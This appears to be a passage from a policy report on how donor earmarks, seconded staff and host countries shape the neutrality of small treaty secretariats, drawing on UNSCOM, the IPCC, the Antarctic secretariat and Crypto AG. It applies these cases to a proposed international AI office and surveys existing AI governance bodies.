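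Donor money could also affect what an agency says, which its spending patterns would not show. Forced Migration Review reports that only 9 per cent of governments' contributions to UNHCR in 2022 came without earmarks, compared with 41 per cent of private donations. It also describes the UN's refugee agencies as traditionally cautious about criticising donor governments. An agency could therefore send its money where refugees need it and still say too little when a donor turns refugees away.

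### Do earmarks make an organisation work less well?

Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) argue in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* that another drawback of donor control is that staff who must raise money and report to donors have less time for the work itself. To test this, they took 6,246 World Bank projects for which the Bank's own evaluators had rated staff performance from 1 to 6, and compared those with some earmarked money to those that relied on core funds. They adjusted for country, economic sector and year of approval, and then also for project size and whether the project was a pilot.

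Heinzel and colleagues estimate that earmarked projects scored 0.066 points lower on a six-point scale. The standard error is 0.033, so the true difference could plausibly range from almost zero to about 0.13 points, and even 0.13 points is small on this scale.

Donors might also favor projects that would have gone badly under any funding. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that donors like some types of loan more than others. They used the share of earmarked projects among loans of the same type in the same year to predict which projects would have earmarked money, then compared ratings using those predictions. The estimated loss rose to 0.47 points.

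This larger figure is correct only if a loan type's popularity with donors affects the ratings solely through earmarking. The researchers tried to ensure this by adjusting for the ratings of other projects with the same type of loan. They acknowledge that the large gap between the two estimates is still a reason to doubt the method. The smaller estimate is probably safer to plan around.

The effect on costs is clearer. The researchers measured supervision costs on a logarithmic scale, where the difference was 0.4257. Converted back into money, this gives:

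e^0.4257 ≈ 1.53

Earmarked projects therefore cost about one and a half times as much to supervise.

The harm was not universal. Earmarked projects did not have significantly worse outcomes, even though the staff got lower ratings. Projects where a donor shared the costs directly, without a trust fund, showed no loss of performance either, though they cost more. Results were mixed at four other development organisations. The African Development Bank had a significant loss of 0.39 points, but the differences at the Asian bank, the Caribbean bank (with only 14 projects in the sample) and the International Fund for Agricultural Development were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

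World Bank projects are very different from treaty talks, and the ratings do not measure neutrality. But the reporting problem could easily be worse in a small secretariat, because the same person may have to write to donors and prepare the next meeting.

### Two small offices with different money

Some treaties have no full organisation and rely on an implementation support unit, a very small office that helps governments keep their promises. The units for the Biological Weapons Convention and the Mine Ban Convention are both in Geneva and have almost the same number of staff, but they are funded differently.

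| | Biological Weapons Convention unit | Mine Ban Convention unit |
|---|---|---|
| Year of mandate | 2006 | 2001 |
| Posts | 4 | 3.6 |
| Housed in | The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining |
| Who pays for the staff | All states parties, through assessed contributions | States parties that choose to give |
| Main financial risk | Late payment, and no agreement to expand | A donor stops giving |

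In the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Financial Update* (2025), the director describes the unit's aim as independent advice and tells the states parties that "we are responsive and responsible to you". The unit has to ask those same states for money every year. Its presentation to donors, *Eleventh Annual Pledging Conference* (2026), sets out a 2026 plan that costs $769,221. Salaries account for 88 per cent of that, or about $188,000 for each full-time post. If a government stopped giving $190,000 a year, the unit would lose roughly one person from a staff of fewer than four.

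The unit has a five-year work plan for 2025 to 2029, but the plan does not oblige anyone to fund it, and the unit's permanent staff depend on donations. The treaty's formal meetings have firmer funding because governments owe assessed contributions for them, which cover costs such as conference rooms and interpreters. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Financial status of assessed contributions pursuant to Article 14* (2025) shows that the office had collected 98 per cent of the $642,600 needed for the December 2025 meeting by the day before it opened.

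The Biological Weapons Convention's Implementation Support Unit does not have to look for donors in this way. In a background document for a 2025 UN conference, the unit describes itself as "entirely funded by the States Parties". It handles the annual reports in which governments disclose research laboratories, disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes. By 12 September 2025, it had received 108 of that year's reports, close to the record of 113. The reports are meant to reduce suspicion between governments, so it helps that no single donor pays for the staff who collect them.

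Voluntary money still pays for much of the activity around the unit. For example, the European Union funded a regional workshop in Qatar and a fellowship for young scientists. This division seems sensible because if the European Union stopped paying, governments would lose a useful workshop, but the unit could still collect their reports.

Assessed contributions have problems too, because governments do not always pay them. CBW Events, which covers the treaty's meetings, reports that delegates disagreed in August 2025 about what to do with members in arrears. By December, it reports, they were discussing payment plans for governments that had owed money for three years or more. The UN regularly publishes statements of who has paid, so other members can at least see who is behind.

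Expanding the unit is also hard. Governments have been negotiating measures to strengthen the treaty, and CBW Events cites estimates that the first phase would cost two to three times the current budget. Finance ministries that expect no growth in such budgets would need persuading. Delegates also disagreed about a proposed fund for cooperation and assistance, which could use voluntary contributions, assessed contributions or both.

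All of this depends on consensus. Since 2022, Russia's objections to how observers take part have prevented the annual meetings from adopting their rules of procedure. As a result, CBW Events writes, governments have not properly discussed the unit's budget or annual report there. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that delegates planned a three-day meeting in December but closed it on the first day. They did agree on dates for 2026. The case is more worrying because a dispute unrelated to the unit's money was enough to block discussion of it.

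The Biological Weapons Convention's reliance on assessed contributions looks safer for a secretariat serving rival AI powers. A unit that stays too small is a serious problem, but the treaty's members can still trust its register. But the comparison cannot prove that assessed money makes advice more neutral, because the treaties differ in much more than their funding, and neither unit's budget would show whether its staff had softened their advice to please someone.

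### When a foundation offers to pay a government's dues

The core budget of the UN climate secretariat also depends on shares that governments agree in advance. The United States has the largest share, and in some years it has not paid in full. When President Trump announced in 2017, and again in January 2025, that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, the businessman Michael Bloomberg offered to help cover the American share through his foundation. The secretariat welcomed the offer in 2025.

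Such an offer can save jobs, and a secretariat short of money would find it very hard to refuse. But it replaces a payment a government owes with a gift a foundation can stop. It also reduces the pressure on the government to pay, since the office keeps running and the government keeps its vote. Bloomberg has campaigned for years to close coal power stations, so a government that relies on coal might reasonably ask whether the secretariat will become more sympathetic to his views, even if he asks for nothing.

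The equivalent for an AI office would be a large AI company offering to pay its home government's dues. This would be harder to defend, because the office might have to record whether that company had reported its accidents on time. WHO has a rule against accepting money from private companies for setting standards and similar work, though Daugirdas points out that no parallel rule covers money from governments.

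### How much one donor can take away

Suppose an AI secretariat has 15 posts, each costing $200,000 a year, for a total of $3 million. Five governments pay 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10 per cent of this. The number of posts that depend on a donor is its share of the budget multiplied by 15:

- A donor paying 40 per cent supports 0.40 × 15 = 6 posts.
- A donor paying 20 per cent supports 0.20 × 15 = 3 posts.

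If the largest donor leaves, six people lose their jobs. A rule that no donor may pay more than 20 per cent of the budget would reduce this to three. A 20 per cent cap requires at least five donors to fill the budget, and a 10 per cent cap requires at least ten.

With only five donors and a cap of 20 per cent each, every donor in this example must pay exactly 20 per cent of the office's funding. The smallest gives only $300,000, so unless some donors pay more, the office can accept at most five times that, or $1.5 million. This pays for seven posts, with $100,000 left over, so the office would have cut eight posts to avoid the risk of losing six.

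A looser rule would set the cap at 20 per cent of the approved budget, regardless of how much the office collects. The largest donor could then give $600,000, and the office would have $2.4 million, enough for 12 posts. If that donor later left, nine posts would remain, the same number as without a cap. The departure would be less disruptive under the cap only because the office would already have given up three posts.

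It might be better to accept the full $1.2 million, hire 12 people and put the spare $600,000 in a reserve. If the donor left the next year, the other four would still pay $1.8 million, and the reserve would cover the rest of the 12 salaries for a year, giving the director time to find new money. A threat to leave would also be weaker, because the donor would know that its departure would not cause immediate dismissals. But donors may dislike seeing their money sit in a bank, and some may ask for it back.

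Having more donors also means that somebody leaves more often. If each of five equal donors has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41, or 41 per cent

An office with a single donor would have only a 10 per cent chance of a cut each year, but the cut would take all 15 posts. The average loss is 1.5 posts a year in both cases. Most directors would prefer the smaller and more frequent cuts, because the office can survive them and no donor can threaten to close it.

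However, donors' decisions may be linked. If two allied governments each pay 20 per cent and leave together, the office loses six posts, as it would without the cap. An AI office would have to decide whether to count a company and its home government as one donor, preferably before either offers money.

### What the safeguards cost

A broad base of donors can help protect neutrality even without a strict cap. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports voluntary contributions from 44 donors in 2025, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. It is encouraging that the United States, China and Russia all fund the same institute. But an office with 44 donors could still depend on one of them for half its budget.

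Multi-year pledges delay any threat to cut funding, since a donor that has promised three years of money cannot easily punish the office for something it publishes in the first. The pledges should end in different years, because if all five donors had to renew at once, the office would risk losing every post in the same month. Many governments are reluctant to pledge this way, partly because their parliaments vote on budgets each year. Only 10 per cent of UNHCR's voluntary contributions in 2022 came from multi-year pledges, according to Forced Migration Review, although the UN agency for Palestinian refugees received 40 per cent of its government donations this way.

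The members can also approve a budget for several years without already having the money. The CCM Implementation Support Unit's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the small office for the treaty on cluster munitions, describes a budget framework for 2021 to 2026 and audited accounts for its trust fund. A framework like this gives donors a common plan to pay for, so they have less reason to invent their own projects.

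A pooled fund puts all voluntary money into one account, which the office spends on a programme the members have approved together. This removes most earmarks and lets the office write one report for everyone. It is hard to get donors to use such a fund. WHO created a category of flexible contributions around 2004, but these made up only 4 per cent of voluntary contributions in 2016 and 2017. Graham describes a similar problem at the UN, where governments agreed in 2018 to give more unearmarked money, yet the unearmarked share of voluntary funding then fell. She expects that any move away from earmarks will probably reduce total funding.

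WHO had more success with a different approach. Since 2013, its members have approved the whole budget, including the part that depends on voluntary contributions, and have capped how much the organisation may collect for each category of work. A donor can still choose which programme to fund, but cannot make it grow without limit. An AI secretariat could use a similar rule to stop a well-funded training scheme from crowding out its register of accidents.

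A public register of contributions is cheap and does not require anyone to refuse money. An entry might read: "Government A, $400,000 for 2027, only for the database of safety tests, on condition that it receives a report every three months." WHO and the UN human rights office already publish who gave money and how much, but Daugirdas found that they did not reveal the detailed conditions. She doubts that telling only the member governments would be enough to provoke action. But if the conditions are published in full, donors may make their demands in conversation instead of in writing.

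Daugirdas argues for written rules partly because unwritten ones depend on who happens to work in the office. A 2012 inspection found that about 45 per cent of people working in the UN system did not have regular staff contracts. Someone on a short contract may not know why a colleague refused a donor's condition, and may have little reason to risk the next grant by refusing it too. Daugirdas also wants more disclosure of current practices before anyone drafts detailed rules. That seems right, because there is little evidence yet on whether a particular cap or minimum number of donors works.

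Strict rules could also lead donors to give their money elsewhere. Suppose two offices offer to keep the register of AI accidents. One refuses earmarks and caps every donor at 20 per cent, while the other accepts whatever governments and companies will give. Daugirdas thinks such competition could raise standards if donors value an office that others trust, or lower them if donors prefer one that does what they want. The founders can reduce this risk by paying for the register and the minutes through assessed contributions, and applying looser rules to money for workshops and translation. The office would still have to refuse some generous offers, but its core work would not depend on them.

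## What do seconded staff and the host country change?

Governments also provide staff and premises. These contributions barely show up in a budget, so a secretariat can look financially independent even when one government pays half its experts and another decides who gets a visa to visit it.

### Why offices borrow staff

An office may take most of a year to advertise a post for an expert in testing AI systems and agree a contract, while a ministry can second someone within a month and keep paying their salary. If each post costs $200,000 a year, five secondments save the office $1 million a year. Secondment may also be the only way to get certain skills, because the few people who have them already work for governments or companies and would not give up a career for a short contract.

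Secondment can affect an official's loyalty even if nobody at home gives her an order. Suppose a government lends an official to a secretariat for two years, and her home ministry will choose her next job. If her government files an accident report late, she can record this honestly and still worry about what her future boss will think. She may also have read other governments' confidential reports, and she will remember them when she goes home.

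Short loans also cost the office time. Suppose it has ten posts and each newcomer needs six months to learn the job:

- If everyone stays two years, five people arrive each year, and the office loses 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 years of work, a quarter of its total.
- If everyone stays six years, fewer than two people arrive each year, and the office loses about 0.8 years of work, or 8 per cent.

### Lent inspectors in Iraq

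After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify this, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with nuclear weapons. UNSCOM was an inspectorate that Iraq accepted only because it had lost the war, so UNSCOM's staff worked under much more suspicion than most treaty officials do. But like any new office, UNSCOM had to choose between borrowing staff and hiring them.

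Borrowing staff and equipment seemed sensible at the time, because many Security Council members and inspectors expected UNSCOM's job to take perhaps no more than a year, according to a history by its successor, UNMOVIC. In the *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001), Ewen Buchanan, a spokesman for both bodies, says that governments paid the professional staff and the UN paid only support staff such as accountants, travel clerks and secretaries. An inspector from the British army, for example, stayed on the army's payroll and got about $100 a day from the UN for hotels and other local costs. Governments also provided French gas masks, British computers, American laboratory equipment and German helicopters.

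In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), UNSCOM's American deputy head describes how the commission recruited staff. Its chairman would write to a government asking for a particular person, or for anyone with certain skills. In the second case, the government chose whom to send. Many of these people came from national security establishments. Duelfer considered this unavoidable because UNSCOM needed specialists such as ballistic missile experts, who could not be found at organizations like the Red Cross.

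UNSCOM's early neglect of biology shows how much the right expertise mattered. The commission had no full-time biologist until 1994, which Duelfer calls a big oversight. While preparing to monitor Iraqi laboratories, staff discovered that Iraq had bought tons of growth medium, a material for growing microbes that laboratories normally buy by the kilogram. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme.

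Duelfer was on loan from the US State Department. He could tell the chairman, Rolf Ekeus, what different parts of the American government really wanted. Iraqi diplomats, whom Washington refused to speak to, could also talk to him, although he had no authority to represent American views. A neutral official without his contacts would have been less useful to both Ekeus and the Iraqis. But an American had held the deputy's post from the start, and other governments increasingly resented this. In 1997, Russia's commissioner proposed having five deputies, one from each permanent member of the Security Council. The other commissioners did not agree.

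### What the inspectors took home

When the interviewer asked how much of UNSCOM's information went back to governments through its staff, Duelfer replied, "Frankly, a lot." Staff signed a contract promising not to take instructions from governments or share information without permission. But many experts came for only a week or two, or a few months, and then went back to their old jobs.

UNSCOM had to share some information with the governments that supported it. If it wanted Russian engineers to assess an Iraqi engine, it had to show them the engine. The United States flew a U-2 surveillance plane over Iraq for UNSCOM and covered the cost, which Duelfer put at about $7 million a year, and UNSCOM had to tell the Americans where to point the cameras. In Bahrain, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office called Gateway, where inspectors on their way to Iraq could get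 maps, cameras and a secure meeting room. UNSCOM gave the inspectors no instructions about using Gateway or talking to its staff afterwards. Duelfer admits that the supporting governments were bound to learn something from these conversations.

Buchanan distinguishes two accusations of spying. One was that UNSCOM knowingly collected information for the United States, and the other was that American agencies used its inspections as cover without its knowledge. The Institute for Public Accuracy quotes a 1999 *Washington Post* report that makes the second accusation, saying that American intelligence services had spent three years placing agents and eavesdropping equipment in inspection teams. Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus as chairman, denied that UNSCOM's staff were spies or had helped anyone spy.

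Buchanan did not know how much of this was true, but noted that American officials had not denied the press reports. He also thought the accusations were unfair to the thousands of people who had left comfortable jobs to handle dangerous weapons in a hostile country. Most of them probably did nothing wrong, but Iraq could not tell which inspectors were spies, so a few spies would have been enough to discredit the rest.

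In 1992, the UN would not reveal the backgrounds of UNSCOM's 900 experts, who came from more than 35 countries. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that this secrecy fed Iraqi conspiracy theories. The experts may have needed the protection, but the policy also kept UNSCOM from showing how many of them had no connection to intelligence work.

In October 1997, Iraq barred American inspectors, and UNSCOM withdrew its staff for the first time. Inspections stopped in December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. Hans Blix, who later led UNSCOM's successor, said in an interview reproduced by Global Policy Forum that intelligence agents had apparently been collecting data that was later used to attack Iraqi military targets. If so, Iraq had a practical reason to keep inspectors out of even those sites that had no banned weapons.

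### What changed when the UN hired the inspectors

In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Blix's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) made most of the staff UN employees, who are not allowed to take instructions from governments. Article 100 of the UN Charter also forbids governments to try to influence them.

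| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Employer of the professional staff | Mostly their own governments | The UN |
| Source of their salaries | Mostly their own governments | Iraqi oil revenue, through the UN |
| Experts whom governments lent for free | The usual arrangement | Only in special circumstances, with the chairman's approval |
| Short-term inspectors | Experts on loan for a particular mission | People from a list, after UN training and on UN contracts |

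Governments also lost control over which of their nationals joined. A British minister told Parliament that seven Britons worked full-time for UNMOVIC "as far as we are aware" (Hansard, 2002). The minister added the qualification because UNMOVIC had no duty to tell the British government whom it hired. Blix wanted governments to give intelligence to the inspectors but not to receive any from them.

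These rules removed the lending government's control over salaries and appointments but could not stop a UN employee from telling a friend at home what she had seen. Duelfer argues that borrowed staff are easier to discipline. If one of them leaked, UNSCOM could call the person's government and have them sent home within two days. Dismissing a UN employee required proof that would hold up on appeal. When the evidence was the word of an Iraqi defector in hiding, managers could only move the suspect away from sensitive work.

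Duelfer was defending a system he had helped run, but his point about dismissals is good. It applies best when the lending government did not want the leak. If the government had asked for the information, it could apologise, recall the official and send another.

The change also left UNMOVIC with less experience. By April 2000, about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and the rest had to compete for the new posts. UNMOVIC gave its inspectors at least five weeks of training, which covered Iraqi culture and the history of the weapons programmes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors*. In the United States Institute of Peace's *Disarming Iraq*, the former inspector David Kay asks how UNMOVIC could do more than UNSCOM with fewer people. UNMOVIC expected to have about a hundred inspectors by the end of 2002. The Congressional Research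 Service (2003) warned that the new rules on recruitment and intelligence sharing might hinder inspections.

The new contracts were only partly to blame. By the time UNMOVIC could enter Iraq in late 2002, inspectors had been away for nearly four years, and many useful contacts would have disappeared under any staffing system. Strict rules may even have helped UNMOVIC obtain intelligence. In remarks published by International Information Programs, Blix said that governments would not give their best information to an organisation that failed to protect it.

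UNMOVIC had only a few months in Iraq before the American-led invasion of March 2003, too little time to test whether its rules would have kept spies out. Its greater independence did not prevent the war. UNMOVIC found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and neither did the American-led teams that searched the country afterwards, so inexperience did not cause it to overlook a large arsenal.

### Which countries get the senior posts

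An office that hires its staff directly must still decide which nationals to hire, especially at the top. Novosad and Werker, in *Who Runs the International System?*, examined the nationalities of senior UN Secretariat officials over 60 years. They treat competition for these posts as zero-sum, since a post that goes to a Swede cannot go to an Indian.

Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries were the most over-represented in the posts. Democracy, investment in diplomacy, and economic and military power all helped to predict which countries held them, even after the researchers allowed for the UN's duty to hire competent and honest people. So a government can apparently gain posts by investing in its diplomats as well as by being powerful.

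Countries also tend to keep the posts they have. France has long controlled the leadership of the UN's peacekeeping department, the United States that of political affairs, Britain that of humanitarian affairs, and Russia that of counter-terrorism, according to Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). One government can lead an office that others fund. Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied most of the money for the counter-terrorism office while Russia led it.

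Novosad and Werker found that American influence had declined but that the Secretariat was still pro-American compared with the world at large. This gives other governments reason to be wary of who works in a secretariat, but it does not show that officials favour their own countries. Nordic citizens may get so many posts because other governments regard them as fair. The best evidence of favouritism is in hiring. Across 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country had significantly more of the staff when one of its nationals led the agency.

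An office could respond by rotating its senior posts so that no country always holds the same one. But sharing posts among countries can go wrong, as Russia's proposal for five deputies at UNSCOM shows. Five deputies who each answered to a different capital would probably have made surprise inspections harder to keep secret. Duelfer did not believe Russia's aim was efficiency.

### The climate panel's borrowed teams

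The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, borrows whole teams. Scientists called co-chairs lead each of its three working groups with help from a technical support unit. Governments, mostly those of the co-chairs' own countries, pay for these units. In a budget paper of October 2025, the IPCC thanks 12 governments for supporting the units, including China, France, Malaysia, Pakistan and the United States.

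The units' work goes well beyond administration. *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* describes a unit member who scheduled the assessment, ran meetings, supported the chair, checked the science and co-wrote the technical summary.

This arrangement gives co-chairs a team they trust, with enough scientific training to notice a mistake in a draft. It also keeps the salaries off the panel's budget of about $9 million a year. The sponsor cannot easily slip its opinions into a report, because authors from many countries write it, outside experts review it, and governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. But a country that cannot afford a unit is less likely to have its own people organising the work. The staff also depend on a government with a strong interest in what the panel says about that country's emissions.

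A sponsor can also withdraw its support, as the United States did in February 2025. A few days before the IPCC met in Hangzhou, China, NASA ended its contract for the unit that supports the working group on cutting emissions. The unit's staff would not attend the meeting or continue supporting the panel's work, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting* reports that nine of the unit's ten members were American personnel. The working group's co-chair, Kate Calvin, who was NASA's chief scientist, was also absent.

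The meeting ended without agreement on a timetable for the next reports. The timetable was already in dispute, and the panel's chair, Jim Skea, said the agenda had six days' work for a five-day meeting. The working group had also lost nearly its whole team at once, but it would be wrong to blame the outcome mainly on that.

The panel could replace money more easily than people because it had financial reserves but no reserve of trained staff. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reports that the panel's trust fund had shrunk by about 30 per cent in recent years, partly because American funding had stopped, but that the panel was covering the gap from its reserves. An office that borrows staff could protect itself by taking no more than two or three people from any one government and asking for six months' notice before that government recalls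 them. The UK-hosted secretariat of the International AI Safety Report also relies on one government and would face similar difficulties if that government lost interest.

### What a host country controls

A host country can keep delegates out of a meeting by refusing them visas. In 1988, the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved the debate to Geneva. A small secretariat could rarely afford to move a conference, so a host that delays one delegation's visas by two weeks may decide who takes part.

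Staff also need legal immunities, which normally prevent the host's police from searching the office or reading its archives, and its courts from prosecuting staff for their official work. Without them, a prosecutor in the host country could demand the confidential accident reports of every member government. But immunities work only if the host respects them. UNSCOM's inspection team had the legal right to move freely into, out of and throughout Iraq, but Iraq still barred its American members.

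Iraq also shows how much a determined host can learn. It developed detailed profiles of inspectors and tracked their travel before they arrived, according to the Washington File (2002). Duelfer told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that when a new inspector got lost on the way to a supposedly secret destination, his Iraqi escort gave him directions. UNSCOM's headquarters in Baghdad was a former hotel that Iraq had offered it, and some Iraqis worked there. Hussein Kamal, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he defected in 1995, said Iraq had been paying one of UNSCOM's translators. UNSCOM could not threaten people who informed for Iraq with prison, because the UN has no criminal law of its own.

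Few hosts would go this far, but any host's intelligence service can approach a secretariat's cleaners and drivers, watch who visits, and listen to its phone calls. The host's diplomats can also visit often and informally, while a distant government may send someone only twice a year. Much of this influence is legal, and a headquarters agreement would do little to prevent it.

### The argument over Buenos Aires

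The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 had no permanent secretariat until 2004. Some governments worried about how much power an office would have, according to Down To Earth, but the longest argument was about where to put it. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the British and Argentine claims overlap. Argentina had been offering to host the office in Buenos Aires since 1992. For several years, every member except Britain accepted the offer, and Britain could block it because the members decide by consensus.

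Britain stopped opposing Argentina as the site of the Antarctic secretariat in July 2001. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2001), Argentina had promised to strengthen the civilian, scientific side of its Antarctic programme. MercoPress' *Antarctic Secretariat* (2001) reports that British officials planned to keep up "gentle pressure" for this while the office was being set up. Britain therefore used the choice of site to influence Argentine policy in Antarctica, an issue largely unrelated to where the secretariat should be based.

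The secretariat opened on 1 September 2004 under Jan Huber, who had represented the Netherlands at the treaty's meetings, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty Secretariat open for business*. Huber told MercoPress in 2007 that his office was only a "service unit". It had a budget of $700,000 a year, helped to organise the annual meeting, and collected the reports and minutes of every meeting since 1959. Its small role probably made the location easier to accept. Argentina gained some prestige and convenience, but a host has few opportunities to advance its own claim through an office that stores documents and is led by someone from a country without one.

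The treaty survived the twelve-year wait because its members could meet in one country after another. An agreement that requires governments to report AI accidents within 72 hours would need an office sooner. Its founders could choose a temporary location and set a date to review the choice, though the temporary host would have an advantage at the review if staff had already bought homes and found schools there.

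### Crypto AG and Swiss neutrality

Switzerland seems a natural answer to such disputes, and it will host the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Its reputation for neutrality also helped a Swiss company, Crypto AG, sell encryption machines to governments around the world. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) recounts that the American and West German intelligence services signed a secret agreement on the company in 1970 and operated it together. Some of the machines had weaknesses that let the agencies read messages the customers believed were secret.

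Journalists revealed the full story in February 2020, and a Swiss parliamentary committee investigated. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) translates the committee's main findings. Swiss foreign intelligence had known since 1993 who was behind the company and had used this knowledge to decrypt foreign messages, but did not tell the responsible minister. SecurityWeek reports that the committee held the government partly responsible because the company had exported weak machines for years, even though the government learned of the arrangement only in late 2019.

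The case is awkward for any host that promises neutrality. A Swiss foreign minister could have sincerely assured a delegation in 2010 that Switzerland was not reading its messages, and been wrong. Swissinfo reports that a member of the committee later defended the eavesdropping as a service to the country, especially when Libya was holding Swiss hostages. Switzerland had a good reason to want the information, and other hosts will have good reasons to eavesdrop too.

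During the investigation, *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* wrote that it would be "a disaster for Switzerland’s neutral self-image" if the government had approved the operation and Swiss intelligence had benefited from it. According to Swissinfo's press review, the paper also worried about the country's credibility as a mediator. The committee confirmed that Swiss intelligence had benefited, but did not find that the government had approved the operation. The affair concerned exported machines rather than microphones in Geneva's conference rooms, and governments have kept meeting there. They may have decided that every other host has intelligence services too, and that Switzerland at least has less at stake in most disputes.

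A new office should rely on its host for as little as possible. The members can have their own experts inspect its encryption equipment and keep a second copy of its archive in another country. They can also limit what the office holds. For example, its register needs to show that an accident report arrived on 4 March, but the government that wrote the report could keep the details of how an AI system got past its safeguards, and share them with the other members only after agreeing with them on how to protect the information.

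## Who supports AI negotiations today?

Several bodies support international talks on AI, each doing part of the work for a different group of countries. Most of them support discussions rather than negotiations. Their staff spend much of their time on programmes, reports and travel, and seldom have to record a binding commitment or follow up with a government that has broken one.

### The summits and their pledges

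Since 2023, governments have held a series of global AI summits, each in a different country. The host finds the money, supplies most of the staff and largely sets the agenda. Switzerland will host the 2027 summit in Geneva and the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The Swiss government confirmed its funding a month before President Guy Parmelin announced the plan, so the other governments did not have to agree on a budget.

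They also have little control over the subject, which has changed with each host. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. In a July 2026 update to their memo, Velasco and colleagues find that the series has grown in scale and participation, but that hosts still drive the agenda and the secretariat is still ad hoc. They argue that wider public engagement should not take away from sustained work on frontier AI. Knowing the hosts two years ahead helps a little, since Swiss officials already know they will hand their files to the United Arab Emirates. But because the series is informal, the Emirates would be free to drop the old pledges and start a new list.

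The Partnership on AI, an outside non-profit that several large technology companies founded in 2016, has promised to track past and future summit commitments and to state "exactly where we stand on implementation". It made the promise in *Building Momentum*, a post from the week after the Delhi summit of February 2026. The proposed tracking is close to the register in the Seoul example, and the Swiss hosts could work from a finished table.

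However, the Partnership also plans regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts, and it has its own report to promote, on checking AI systems. It would therefore be advising on policy while keeping the record. It would also have to report on companies it works with. Speakers from Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which both made pledges at Seoul, took part in its Delhi event. This doesn't mean it would hide a broken promise. Readers will be able to judge its tracking by whether it shows the evidence for each entry and whether it ever lists its own partners as late.

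### Scientific reports and joint testing

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI systems can do and what risks they pose. It grew out of the first summit, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The British government pays for the secretariat and houses it in its AI Security Institute. The staff organise the drafting and collect comments from advisers nominated by about 30 governments and several international organisations, while the expert writers decide what goes in. The secretariat cannot require companies to provide data or governments to act on the findings.

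Housing the secretariat in the institute puts the staff close to people who test frontier systems. But the institute also deals confidentially with some of the companies whose products the report describes, so a rival company might wonder whether a damaging sentence came from published research or from a private British test. The writers can remove most of that doubt by relying on sources that anyone can check.

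Britain also coordinates a network of government bodies that test AI systems. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with members from nine countries and the European Union, but not China. In December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the work more exactly, since members bring their own experts to compare testing methods and carry out joint exercises.

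The network has no right to examine a company's system, so it depends on the access each member can get in its own country. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards institute. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the center has agreements to test systems from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

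In June 2026, however, President Trump signed an order that set up a separate voluntary scheme. Developers who take part give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a new system before release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the scheme, and the standards institute is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the scheme will connect to the centre's testing. If it does not, the most useful facts about American systems may be held by agencies that have little reason to share them with a foreign network.

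The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is also trying to organise international testing. At a UN-backed AI summit in Geneva in July 2026, it called on organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources. Two groups could usefully check each other's work. But if they develop separate tests, an American and a Chinese official could both report that a system had passed and mean different things.

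### The OECD's work for the G7

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has no permanent secretariat. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. OECD staff support the process. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they test and guard their systems, and the OECD publishes the answers.

The OECD's members fund its core budget through assessed contributions, and some add voluntary money. Its staff stay in their posts when the G7 presidency changes each year. They run a questionnaire for companies, but cannot inspect a company or punish one for leaving something out. The questionnaire is fairly easy to run impartially because it requires little judgement from the staff, but a careful company can answer every question and reveal very little.

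Permanent staff cannot make political leaders pay attention. The OECD's reporting framework was updated in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of G7 digital ministers. A month later, G7 leaders met at Évian in France, had a working lunch with technology executives and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues found that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. Officials can still run a questionnaire without their leaders' help, but a company deciding whether to spend weeks on its answers may take the omission as a sign that nobody important will read them.

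With China outside both the G7 and the OECD, the arrangement works best for countries that already cooperate closely.

### The United Nations Global Dialogue

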